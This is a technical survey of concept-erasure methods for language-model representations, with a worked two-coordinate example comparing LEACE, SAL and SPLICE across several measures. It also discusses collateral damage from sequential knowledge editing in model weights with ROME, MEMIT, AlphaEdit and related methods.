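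| Model | Score | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

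All three erasers removed most of the stereotype effect. SPLICE kept the strongest factual effect, which makes it the best choice for someone who wants the model to rely on facts. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE pushed the factual effect well above its original level, so LEACE is less damaging there if the goal is to change nothing except the stereotype.

The pattern resembles the two-coordinate example, where SPLICE's output was a constant multiple of LEACE's. In all three Llama models, the logarithm of SPLICE's factual coefficient is 1.25 to 1.28 times the logarithm of LEACE's. SPLICE may therefore be amplifying the factual information that LEACE also keeps.

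An experiment on images shows the same tendency. Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to erase smiling from photographs of faces while protecting glasses, in data where the two usually went together. SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and often lightened it for people without them.

The amplification can become excessive when SPLICE edits several layers. In the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual coefficient from 15.71 to 78.17, while LEACE raised it to 26.12.

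On Winobias, which tests whether a model can work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to, applying SPLICE at the last layer improved accuracy more than the other erasers did in two of the three models. But in Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to more layers. They suspect this happened because of the number of things SPLICE had to protect, since the task label had 40 possible professions. Each extra constraint leaves SPLICE less freedom to keep the edit small.

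### Tracing the cost as erasure proceeds

SPLICE prevents only linear predictors from recovering the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* presents Obliviator, a method that aims to stop nonlinear predictors too. The method measures the dependence between representation and concept with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

HSIC compares two tables. One records how similar each pair of inputs is by representation, and the other how similar they are by concept label. If K and L are these tables for n inputs, the estimate is

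HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when inputs with similar representations tend to have similar labels. With a suitable similarity function, its true value is zero only if the representation and the concept are fully independent.

In the earlier example with one cluster in each quadrant, diagonally opposite clusters share a label. Covariance does not detect this pattern at all. With equally large clusters at (±1, ±1) and similarity defined as exp(−distance²/2), two points with the same label have an average similarity of 0.51, because half of these pairs lie in the same cluster. For two points with different labels, the average is 0.14. If label similarity is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between these averages, or about 0.09.

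Obliviator repeats two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the concept while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation, the current input and, if available, the task label. Then it looks for functions of the output that covary with the information to be kept but not with the concept, and uses their values as the next round's input.

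After each round, the researchers train new classifiers for the concept and the task. They plot task accuracy against concept accuracy and use the resulting trade-off curve to compare erasers at equal leakage.

The table gives such a curve for tweets represented by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. The erased concept is the author's race, as in FaRM's tests. The entries are percentages of correct sentiment predictions. In the 80% column, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English.

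| Race accuracy after erasure | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment are not linked, erasure barely lowers sentiment accuracy. In the 70% column, lowering race accuracy to 75% reduces sentiment accuracy by 0.3 points, but lowering it further to 55% reduces sentiment accuracy by another 11 points. A single measurement early in the process would have shown almost no damage.

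The curve also depends on how thoroughly the researchers test for leakage. FaRM's result on equally skewed tweets, given earlier, looks better than Obliviator's, but FaRM's researchers used one standard neural classifier, while Obliviator's reported the highest accuracy from ten runs of two kinds of classifier. In one of the Obliviator researchers' tests, a neural probe performed at chance on data from which another classifier recovered gender with about 80% accuracy.

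### Why task labels lower the measured cost

HSIC sums many patterns of dependence into one number. When the network has to discard information, it tends to discard weak patterns, since losing them hardly changes the total. Information about a task may be a weak pattern in the representation as a whole but a strong one when measured against the task's own labels. Adding those labels therefore makes the network more likely to keep it.

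The experiments support this explanation. Obliviator was tested on unmodified BERT representations with a yes-or-no task, whether a tweet mentions another user. Task accuracy stayed high when Obliviator had task labels and fell noticeably more when it didn't. Fine-tuning BERT on the task beforehand also helped, presumably because it made task information a larger part of the representation.

Training an eraser with task labels helps preserve accuracy on the task that researchers then measure, but may do little to preserve other information. With labels, Obliviator's training objective gave the task a weight of 4, the current input 0.05 and the original representation 0.02. A good accuracy curve under these settings is evidence that accuracy on the chosen task can survive erasure, but weak evidence that the eraser preserves information in general.

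The researchers also erased gender from four language models' representations of biographies. All four models were released before 2025. The curve for GPT-2 was close to BERT's. Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B kept more of their profession accuracy at the same level of gender leakage, and when the erasure used task labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy even when erasure was complete. The researchers conclude that the stronger models separate gender from profession better, and that the curve partly measures what a model has learned rather than an unavoidable link between gender and profession in the world.

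That is plausible, but the models differ in more than capability. Llama and DeepSeek also have longer vectors (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2), which could make the two concepts easier to separate.

The curves show accuracy only for classifiers retrained on the erased representations. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of coordinates from the original, in which case the model's later layers can't use it.

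### The loss that correlation makes unavoidable

When a concept is correlated with the correct answers to a task, erasing it perfectly also removes information about those answers, which limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a bound for yes-or-no tasks in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If the edited representation is independent of the concept, any classifier that uses only that representation must answer yes equally often for both groups the concept defines. It must therefore make errors if the correct answer is yes for 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

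Within a group, the classifier's share of yes answers can differ from the correct share by no more than its error rate. To give both groups the same share, it has to make enough errors to close the difference between them:

error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |correct share in group 1 − correct share in group 2|.

In this example the error rates must add up to at least 0.6, so with groups of equal size no classifier can exceed 70% accuracy. The same argument works for tasks with more than two possible answers. For professions, the right-hand side becomes the share of one group that would have to change profession to match the other group's mix.

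The bound applies to the data used to measure accuracy. If the concept and task are not linked in that data, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality allows perfect accuracy. The bound also assumes full independence, so accuracy can be higher than it allows if the eraser leaves some leakage or guards only against linear readers.

If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the 80% column of the tweet table has the same shares as the example, and the inequality permits at least 70% accuracy. Sentiment accuracy fell to 57.8% while some information about race remained, so the inequality can't explain the last 12 points of the loss. Those points may still have been unavoidable, because even the original representation gave only 72.4%. The Obliviator paper attributes the steeper loss on skewed data to a biased estimate of the dependence between race and the representation.

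### Budgets for lost accuracy

Avitan and colleagues compared erasers while limiting the drop in accuracy on control concepts to at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. For each method, they reported the edit with the least leakage among those within the limit. Coverage is the number of settings in which a method has at least one edit within the limit.

They used 119 settings. Of these, 39 were the earlier combinations of three concepts and 13 language models, which had 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The controls were profession for gender, helpfulness for safety and the preferred answer for sycophancy. The other 80 used images of faces represented by CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They erased each of 40 attributes, such as "smiling" or "bald", and checked each one against two lists of controls, the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated.

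The paper's own method, MANCE, moves each point only along directions in which neighbouring natural representations vary. It favours the directions with more variation and takes 60 steps, each at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE+ runs LEACE first. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most.

The table gives the average leakage in the 39 language-model settings, in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Coverage is in brackets. IGBP is an older method that repeatedly moves points to the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe.

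| Eraser | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.7 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) | 9.4 (38) | 9.4 (38) |
| LEACE and variance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) | 1.8 (39) | 1.6 (39) |
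| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) | 0.7 (39) | 0.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) | 0.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 10.0 (32) | 9.8 (33) |

MANCE++ left the least leakage at budgets of 3 points or more. At the 1-point budget, MANCE+ was better on both leakage and coverage. Gender was the hardest concept to remove without harming its control, profession. MANCE++ brought gender within half a point of chance in 3 of 13 models under the 1-point budget and in 12 under the 5-point budget, so erasing gender usually meant losing some accuracy on profession.

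The last row shows the variant described earlier, which can move points in any direction. It does much worse under every budget, but the lack of the manifold rule may not be the only reason. The variant uses the same step coefficient, 29.31, for every point, while MANCE++ adjusts the coefficient for each point, typically to between about 14 and 45, and limits how far the point can move. Some of the damage may come from moving certain points too far.

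The comparison also favours methods that produce many candidate edits. Avitan and colleagues evaluated every step on the test data and appear to have chosen the reported step from those same results. They had 60 steps to choose from for MANCE but only one for LEACE. The tightest budget is also close to the measurement noise, because an accuracy of 70% on 2,400 test examples has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

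### How coverage can flatter a method

Average leakage includes only the settings that a method covers, so a method that fails on the hard settings can score better than one that handles them moderately well. The results for face attributes with the most correlated controls show how large this effect can be.

| Eraser | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.9 (20) | 6.2 (37) | 6.4 (40) |
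| INLP | 5.8 (40) | 5.6 (40) | 5.5 (40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (30) |
| MANCE++ | 0.5 (19) | 2.6 (34) | 2.5 (38) |

LEACE makes one edit per attribute regardless of the budget, but its average leakage rises from 3.9 to 6.4 points as the budget loosens because harder attributes enter the average. Obliviator's perfect score under the 1-point budget comes from two attributes, "chubby" and "pale skin", and LEACE also leaves no leakage on either.

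Avitan and colleagues' paper gives two versions of Obliviator's language-model results under the 1-point budget. One shows no leakage across 13 settings, and the other shows 4.3 points of leakage across all 39, with 13 at chance. Counting only the settings where erasure succeeded in the better figure would explain the discrepancy.

Comparing two methods only on settings that both cover would remove this bias. Another remedy is to treat each setting a method doesn't cover as if the method had left the representation unedited, so that failing to meet the budget counts against it.

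### Only the listed tasks count

The result can depend on which attributes are used as controls. When Avitan and colleagues erased "male" from the face representations and checked the five least correlated attributes, including blurriness and pale skin, MANCE++ left no leakage within the 1-point budget. When they checked the five most correlated attributes instead, including lipstick, heavy make-up and the absence of a beard, no edit met that budget. For these attributes, the best edit under the 3-point and 5-point budgets left 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE alone.

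Zhao and Gordon's inequality helps explain this. The correlation between "male" and "wearing lipstick" is about 0.8 in these data. If half the faces had each attribute, the share wearing lipstick would differ by 0.8 between the sexes, and no probe could detect lipstick with more than 60% accuracy once the representation was independent of "male". A probe that started at 90% would lose at least 30 points. That loss alone would lower the average over five controls by at least 6 points, more than the 5-point budget allows.

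A control is also useless if the probe couldn't predict it before the edit. After MANCE++ erased safety under the 5-point budget, accuracy on helpfulness was unchanged to a tenth of a point in 10 of 13 models. The edit may have been very precise, or the probe may have given nearly every input the same answer both before and after it. Similarly, if only 5% of faces have an attribute, a probe that never detects it is still 95% accurate, so an eraser could destroy all information about it and stay within a 5-point budget.

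A good task score can miss a large loss of other information, and Obliviator's experiments include an extreme case. At one stage of erasing gender from fine-tuned BERT representations, accuracy had fallen to about 60% for gender but was still about 85% for profession. By then, Obliviator had reduced each vector from 768 numbers to three. Three numbers can be enough to separate most of the 28 professions, but they can hold little else that an ordinary classifier could have read from the original vector.

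## One worked example scored by every measure

Activation distance, output loss, information and task accuracy can rank the same erasers differently. A representation with two coordinates and four possible values is small enough that we can trace each difference in ranking to its cause.

Let x = (z, y), where z is the concept to erase and y is the task label. For example, z could be a person's gender and y whether the person is a professor. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree in 90% of cases, so their correlation is 0.8. The frozen reader predicts y from the second coordinate alone, multiplying it by 3 to get the logit for y = +1. On unedited inputs, it therefore always gives the correct answer a probability of 95%.

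This reader doesn't use z, so a good amnesic test should show no effect. Zeroing the first coordinate would leave the reader's output unchanged, but it wouldn't erase z, because the second coordinate also has a covariance of 0.8 with z. Any linear eraser that guards z therefore has to alter the second coordinate, which the reader uses.

### Three erasers, one surviving number

The average representation is (1, 0.8) when z = 1 and (−1, −0.8) when z = −1, so a linear eraser must delete the direction (1, 0.8). A projection that deletes only this direction keeps a single number, u = y − 0.8z, and multiplies it by a fixed vector, and the three erasers differ only in that vector.

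- **LEACE** moves each point along the deleted direction according to the best linear prediction of z. Here z is one of the coordinates, so the prediction is exact. LEACE subtracts z(1, 0.8), which gives (0, u).
- **SAL**, the method of Shao and colleagues, projects orthogonally, so its output lies at right angles to (1, 0.8). It gives (−0.8, 1)u/1.64.
- **SPLICE** must also preserve the covariance with y, which is (0.8, 1). Its output therefore lies along (0.8, 1). Since u is 0.36 at that point, SPLICE gives (0.8, 1)u/0.36.

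For comparison, the table adds a fourth edit that replaces every vector with zeros. The coding rate allows a squared error of 0.2 per vector.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | SAL | SPLICE | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance | 0 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| Mean squared change in second coordinate | 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Frozen reader's cross-entropy (nats) | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.478 | 0.156 | 0.693 |
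| KL divergence from original output (nats) | 0 | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.107 | 0.502 |
| Frozen reader's accuracy on y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Refitted linear reader's accuracy on y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Squared covariance with y kept | 100% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Coding rate (bits) | 2.92 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 2.77 | 0 |
| Information kept about x (bits) | 1.469 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 1.469 | 0 |

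### Why the largest edit has the lowest loss

SPLICE's mean squared distance is more than twice that of deleting everything, yet it has the lowest cross-entropy and KL divergence of the four edits. SPLICE also changes the second coordinate the most, so its extra movement is not only in the first coordinate, which the reader doesn't use.

The explanation is in the logits that the reader gives to the correct answer.

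| Inputs | Unedited | LEACE | SAL | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and y agree (90%) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.67 |
| z and y disagree (10%) | 3 | 5.40 | 3.29 | 15 |

When z and y agree, subtracting 0.8z removes most of y and leaves the reader's prediction uncertain. SPLICE multiplies what is left by 2.78, which restores some of the confidence. When z and y disagree, SPLICE raises the logit from 3 to 15. This increase accounts for 90% of the mean squared change in the second coordinate, so squared distance counts it as severe damage. But it only raises the probability of the correct answer from 95% to nearly 100%, which is a small improvement in cross-entropy.

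LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change in the reader's output, as the theorem on frozen linear readers guarantees. If we used the second coordinate as the reader's numerical estimate of y and scored it by squared error, the errors would be 0.64, 0.69 and 1.78, with LEACE's the lowest.

*LEACE* justifies the squared norm with a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. For this reader, the approximation gives 0.13 for LEACE, 0.14 for SAL and 0.36 for SPLICE. That is about half the actual divergence for LEACE and SAL but more than three times the actual divergence for SPLICE, so the approximation reverses the ranking. Even LEACE's edit, the smallest that an affine eraser can make while guarding z, is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

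### How much depends on the reader

The KL ranking depends on how confident the reader was before erasure. If the reader multiplies the second coordinate by 1 instead of 3, it gives the correct answer a probability of 73% before erasure. The KL divergence is then 0.068 for LEACE, 0.076 for SAL and 0.096 for SPLICE, which is the same order as the ranking by distance. SPLICE still has the lowest cross-entropy, at 0.409, compared with 0.554 for LEACE and 0.599 for SAL.

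Stretching the output lowers cross-entropy in this example because u always has the same sign as y, so the reader can only become more confident in correct answers. An eraser that outputs (0, 10u) gives the original reader a cross-entropy of 0.002, well below the unedited 0.049, though its KL divergence matches SAL's to two decimal places. A low loss after erasure may therefore reflect a rescaled signal. The lowest KL divergence that any affine eraser can reach while guarding z is 0.091, for an output of (0, 3.76u), so SPLICE is close to optimal by this measure but not optimal here either.

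SPLICE looks much worse with a different reader. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model relies on z, and the model's reader predicts y from the first coordinate alone, with a logit of 3z. This reader is right 90% of the time. After LEACE, its logit is always zero and it can only guess, which is the correct result for a reader that used only z. After SAL, the first coordinate has the opposite sign to y, so the reader is always wrong. After SPLICE, the first coordinate has the same sign as y, so the reader's accuracy rises to 100%. The researcher would conclude that z had been lowering the model's accuracy, but the increase comes from SPLICE writing y into the coordinate that used to hold z.

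So I would be wary of treating SPLICE's good scores in the table as a reason to use it in amnesic tests. They are a better reason for an engineer to use it when the only goal is to predict y.

### Refitted readers

A refitted linear reader needs only the sign of u, so it predicts y perfectly after any of the three erasers, and we can't infer its accuracy from differences in distance. The refitting theorem of Holstege and colleagues would imply identical predictions, but it assumes that the loss has a single best solution. Cross-entropy has no best solution here because a straight threshold separates the two answers perfectly, so larger weights always lower the loss further towards zero.

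Squared error has a single best solution. Whichever eraser is used, the refitted reader outputs u, and its mean squared error rises from 0 before the edit to 0.64. By squared error, it has therefore lost 64% of the variance in y, although it has lost nothing by accuracy or cross-entropy.

Adding a penalty on large weights makes the erasers differ again. To output u, the reader needs weights whose squares sum to 0.08 after SPLICE, 1 after LEACE and 1.64 after SAL, so the penalty interferes least after SPLICE.

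Retained covariance and the coding rate also favour SPLICE, for much the same reason. All three outputs lie on a line and contain the same number u, so their coding rates would be equal if we rescaled them to the same average squared length. In the BERT biographies with the same 90% match, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. The example comes close to the figure for LEACE (7.9%) but not for SAL (4.8%), since two coordinates can't reproduce the geometry of 768.

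### What remains of the concept

The four possible inputs give four different values of u, so all three erasers keep all 1.469 bits of information about x, including the full 1 bit about z.

| u | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| y | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Probability | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |

A nonlinear classifier with three thresholds recovers z every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows the same weakness in another four-point example, where a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE.

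Even a single threshold at zero identifies z with 90% accuracy. This doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which Ravfogel and colleagues define by log loss rather than accuracy. The refitted reader uses the same threshold to predict y, and any perfect prediction of y can be used to guess z with at least 90% accuracy. The reader still predicts "professor" for 90% of one gender and 10% of the other, the same rates as before the edit.

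### What perfect erasure would cost

An output that is independent of z can keep at most H(x|z) = 0.469 bits of information about x. The perfect erasure function from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reaches this bound. It pairs the two groups' representations by probability, so its output here is the product yz, which shows whether the two labels agree.

The product is +1 in 90% of cases whatever the value of z, so it reveals nothing about z. Together with z it identifies x, so it scores as the best possible perfect eraser when measured by mutual information. But it is also +1 in 90% of cases whatever the value of y, so it contains no information about the task, and a refitted reader can only guess y.

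A different output keeps the same number of bits and is more useful. Rassouli and Gündüz (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy*, studied how much an output can reveal about useful data while remaining independent of private data. For a two-valued private variable they proved that the maximum is

H(y) − (1 − m)H(z),

where m takes the lower of each answer's probabilities in the two groups and adds them up. Here both answers have a lower probability of 0.1, so m is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.2 bits.

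Their algorithm reaches it with an eraser that outputs y whenever z and y disagree. When they agree, the eraser outputs y one time in nine and a blank otherwise. Each answer then appears 10% of the time in each group, and the blank 80% of the time, so the output is independent of z. A reader learns y in 20% of cases and has to guess in the rest, which gives 60% accuracy.

No predictor that is independent of z can do better. The correct answer is +1 for 90% of one group and 10% of the other, so by Zhao and Gordon's inequality the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.8. With groups of equal size, accuracy can't exceed 60%.

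Someone who knew z could work out y from either output, so both keep 0.469 bits about x. But one supports 60% accuracy on y and the other 50%. The total doesn't show which bits survived, so an eraser that maximises it won't necessarily keep the useful ones.

The frozen reader also separates them from the linear erasers. Putting yz in the second coordinate and zero in the first gives a mean squared distance of 3, well below SPLICE's 4.56. But the reader treats yz as y, so it is confidently wrong half the time. Its cross-entropy is 1.55 nats, more than twice the 0.69 it would have if every vector were zero.

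Avitan and colleagues use two scores, leakage and control accuracy. With y as the control, LEACE, SAL and SPLICE all leave 50 points of leakage and don't reduce control accuracy. The product yz leaves no leakage but reduces control accuracy by 50 points, and the partly blank output leaves none and reduces it by 40. These scores don't capture the differences in the frozen reader's confidence, but they do show that the linear erasers preserved control accuracy by leaving z in place.

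### Adding a little noise

The linear erasers keep everything only because the example has no noise. Suppose each coordinate contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise hardly matters before erasure, because the second coordinate is five standard deviations from zero, so its sign is almost always right.

The noise doesn't change the covariances with z, so the erasers delete the same direction as before. But in 90% of cases u is now only 0.2 from zero, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.26. A refitted linear reader's accuracy on y falls from almost 100% to 80% after any of the three erasers. The best nonlinear reader's accuracy on z also falls to about 80%. In real representations, a projection can therefore destroy information that it would preserve in a noiseless calculation, by leaving a signal too weak to distinguish reliably from the noise.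 The choice between the three erasers still makes no difference to the refitted reader, because rescaling signal and noise together doesn't make them easier to separate.

### When the rankings converge

The disagreements between distance and output loss depend on how strongly z and y correlate. The next table repeats the noiseless calculation with the original reader. The last column is the highest accuracy on y that any predictor independent of z can reach.

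| Correlation | Distance, LEACE | Distance, SAL | Distance, SPLICE | KL, LEACE | KL, SAL | KL, SPLICE | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.047 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 4.56 | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.107 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 19.51 | 0.429 | 0.456 | 0.141 | 52.5% |

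At zero correlation, all three erasers output (0, y) and the reader is unaffected. At 0.2, the rankings by distance and KL still differ, but the choice of eraser hardly matters. For weak correlations, halving the correlation cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter and the differences between erasers to about a sixteenth. At a correlation of 0.2, perfect erasure already lowers the accuracy limit by 10 points, although the linear erasers barely affect the reader.

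Holstege and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. SPLICE's advantage grew as the link between gender and the professor label got stronger, and the same happened with language and toxicity in online comments. They suggest that the three erasers may have done equally well after retraining on all 28 professions because those professions are less strongly linked to gender. They also edited each of the five layers before BERT's last one without retraining the layers that followed. The erasers differed most clearly in the later layers, where the representations covaried more strongly with both gender and profession.

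## Collateral damage from editing and erasing knowledge in weights

The erasers in the worked example changed only the network's activations, but methods that remove or replace a language model's knowledge, such as a single fact or everything about Harry Potter, mostly change its weights. The best-known of these methods choose the change by minimising a squared distance, much as LEACE does. Researchers have tested the edited models on general exams and on questions about related subjects.

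An activation eraser is a separate function that runs between two layers, and anyone who controls the model can switch it off. A weight edit replaces a matrix W with W + Δ, so it becomes part of the model and acts on every input that reaches the matrix. If an input reaches the matrix as the vector k, the matrix's output changes by Δk. An edit about Malaysia barely affects questions about football only if Δk is close to zero for the vectors those questions produce.

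### How ROME and MEMIT limit the damage

ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, change individual facts. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain them with the false fact "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". Both methods edit the second matrix of an MLP block and treat it as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix at the last token of "Malaysia" is the key, and the vector that leaves it is the value. An edit has two steps:

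1. Gradient descent searches for a value that makes the model answer "Singapore". The weights don't change yet.
2. A least-squares calculation changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value, while other keys go on producing their old ones as far as possible.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the second step in a form that covers several methods. Δ minimises

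λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ holds a sample of keys for knowledge the model should keep. MEMIT balances the two terms. ROME requires the new facts to hold exactly, which is the limit as λ₁ grows.

Up to a constant factor, the second term is the mean squared change in the layer's output over the sampled keys, which is activation distance under the Euclidean norm. ROME and MEMIT therefore rely on the same assumption as LEACE, that a small average change to activations does little damage.

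The solution also shows where the damage goes. For one new fact with key k, the output for any other key p moves in the same direction as the output for k, by a fraction s of the distance:

s = kᵀC⁻¹p / kᵀC⁻¹k, with C = K₀K₀ᵀ.

Suppose the preserved keys vary equally in every direction, and the edited fact's key k is (1, 0). The edit doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to k, but it moves the output for (0.8, 0.6) 80% as far as the output for the edited fact. Changing λ₁ or λ₂ doesn't alter this share. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* proves the same relation, as a lower bound, for an image-editing method with the same objective.

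A least-squares edit mostly disturbs keys that resemble the edited one. If such keys are rare in the sample, this disturbance barely affects the average, just as damage to rare tokens can have little effect on average output loss.

### AlphaEdit's null space

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to remove the disturbance altogether. It projects the edit onto the null space of K₀, the directions orthogonal to every preserved key, so that ΔK₀ = 0. This is the limit of Liu and colleagues' formula as λ₂ grows. Since the preserved outputs can't change, the method drops the term that protected them. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), it still penalizes interference with earlier edits and the size of the change.

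The guarantee is exact only if the sampled keys leave some directions unused. A large, varied sample usually uses all of them, so in practice the method has to treat directions with very little variation as unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much the outputs for preserved knowledge changed in Llama-3-8B. The change was nonzero, grew as edits accumulated, and was often larger than MEMIT's. The paper attributes this to the approximation of the null space.

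A bound in *Double Projections* helps explain the growth. When an editor treats weakly used directions as empty, the change to a preserved vector is at most the size of the solved update times the largest singular value that the editor ignored. Larger updates can therefore change preserved vectors more. A second weakness is AlphaEdit's use of a fixed sample. The reproducibility study notes that AlphaEdit computes its null space from this sample once, so a key outside the sample is protected only if it lies in the directions the sample covers.

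### What thousands of edits do to a model

Someone who maintains a model will want to correct facts one after another as they change. Gupta and colleagues recount that the early methods ROME and MEMIT caused a catastrophic loss of general ability within a few hundred sequential edits, and that AlphaEdit extended the limit to about 3,000.

Newer evaluations apply more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applied all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing editing methods, and tracked scores on tasks in the style of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Scores fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and PRUNE and RECT, two methods that trim each update. Guessing would usually score higher, so the edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

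Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. But when they solved for all 10,000 facts in one calculation, the model kept both the new facts and its general ability. The damage therefore came from how the sequential methods added each update to the previous ones, not from the number of facts.

A sequential version of MEMIT penalises only the newest update. Each one is small by its own measure, but no term in the objective counts how far the matrix has already drifted. Liu and colleagues bound the drift after t edits for three kinds of editor:

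- **Editors that ignore earlier edits** can add an update of similar size each time, so the bound grows in proportion to t.
- **Editors that protect earlier edits**, as AlphaEdit does, add the old keys to the preserved ones. This shrinks the largest possible update at step t to a multiple of 1/t, and the total grows like the logarithm of t.
- **An editor equivalent to solving everything at once**, which Liu and colleagues derive, also revises its earlier changes. Its bound doesn't grow with t.

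These are worst cases, but the models failed in the order the bounds suggest, and the third kind of editor held up best. The table shows MEMIT in this form on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and locality measures whether the model keeps its original output on inputs unrelated to the edits.

| Edits | New facts learned (%) | Locality (%) | MMLU (%) | Weight norm, layer 4 |
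|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |

The benchmark scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so a two-point drop on MMLU is within the noise. Without a locality score for the unedited model, it is hard to tell how much of the low score is due to editing, but locality fell by more than a fifth over the same edits while MMLU barely changed.

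Other designs also avoid collapse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) applied up to 30,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's scores on five GLUE tasks stayed largely stable with three editors that use lifelong normalisation, which rescales each new edit using running statistics from earlier ones. Scores fell quickly with other editors. The collapse reported in 2024 came from particular update rules, and these newer rules delay it by tens of thousands of edits.

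### Whether the size of the weights predicts the damage

If edits do damage by accumulating, the size of the edited matrix might be a sign of that damage. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and measured the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The norm grew more than tenfold in the edited layers with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit.

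Through a mechanism called "importance hacking", an edited layer can make the model output new facts by outweighing the other layers, including those that other tasks depend on. This is possible because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the final answer.

Their remedy, ENCORE, adds a penalty on norm growth to the least-squares objective. It also stops the gradient search for a new value as soon as the new fact is the model's most probable answer. Without early stopping, Llama-3-8B gave edited facts an average probability of 75% to 99%, compared with 49% for facts it had learned in training. Early stopping alone delayed the loss of ability with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With both changes, 10,000 edits did not reduce the models' performance on six general tasks. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened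 on the norm. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* also intervened on the norm, and its editor made all 20,877 edits without collapse, although performance on one task, paraphrase detection, declined noticeably.

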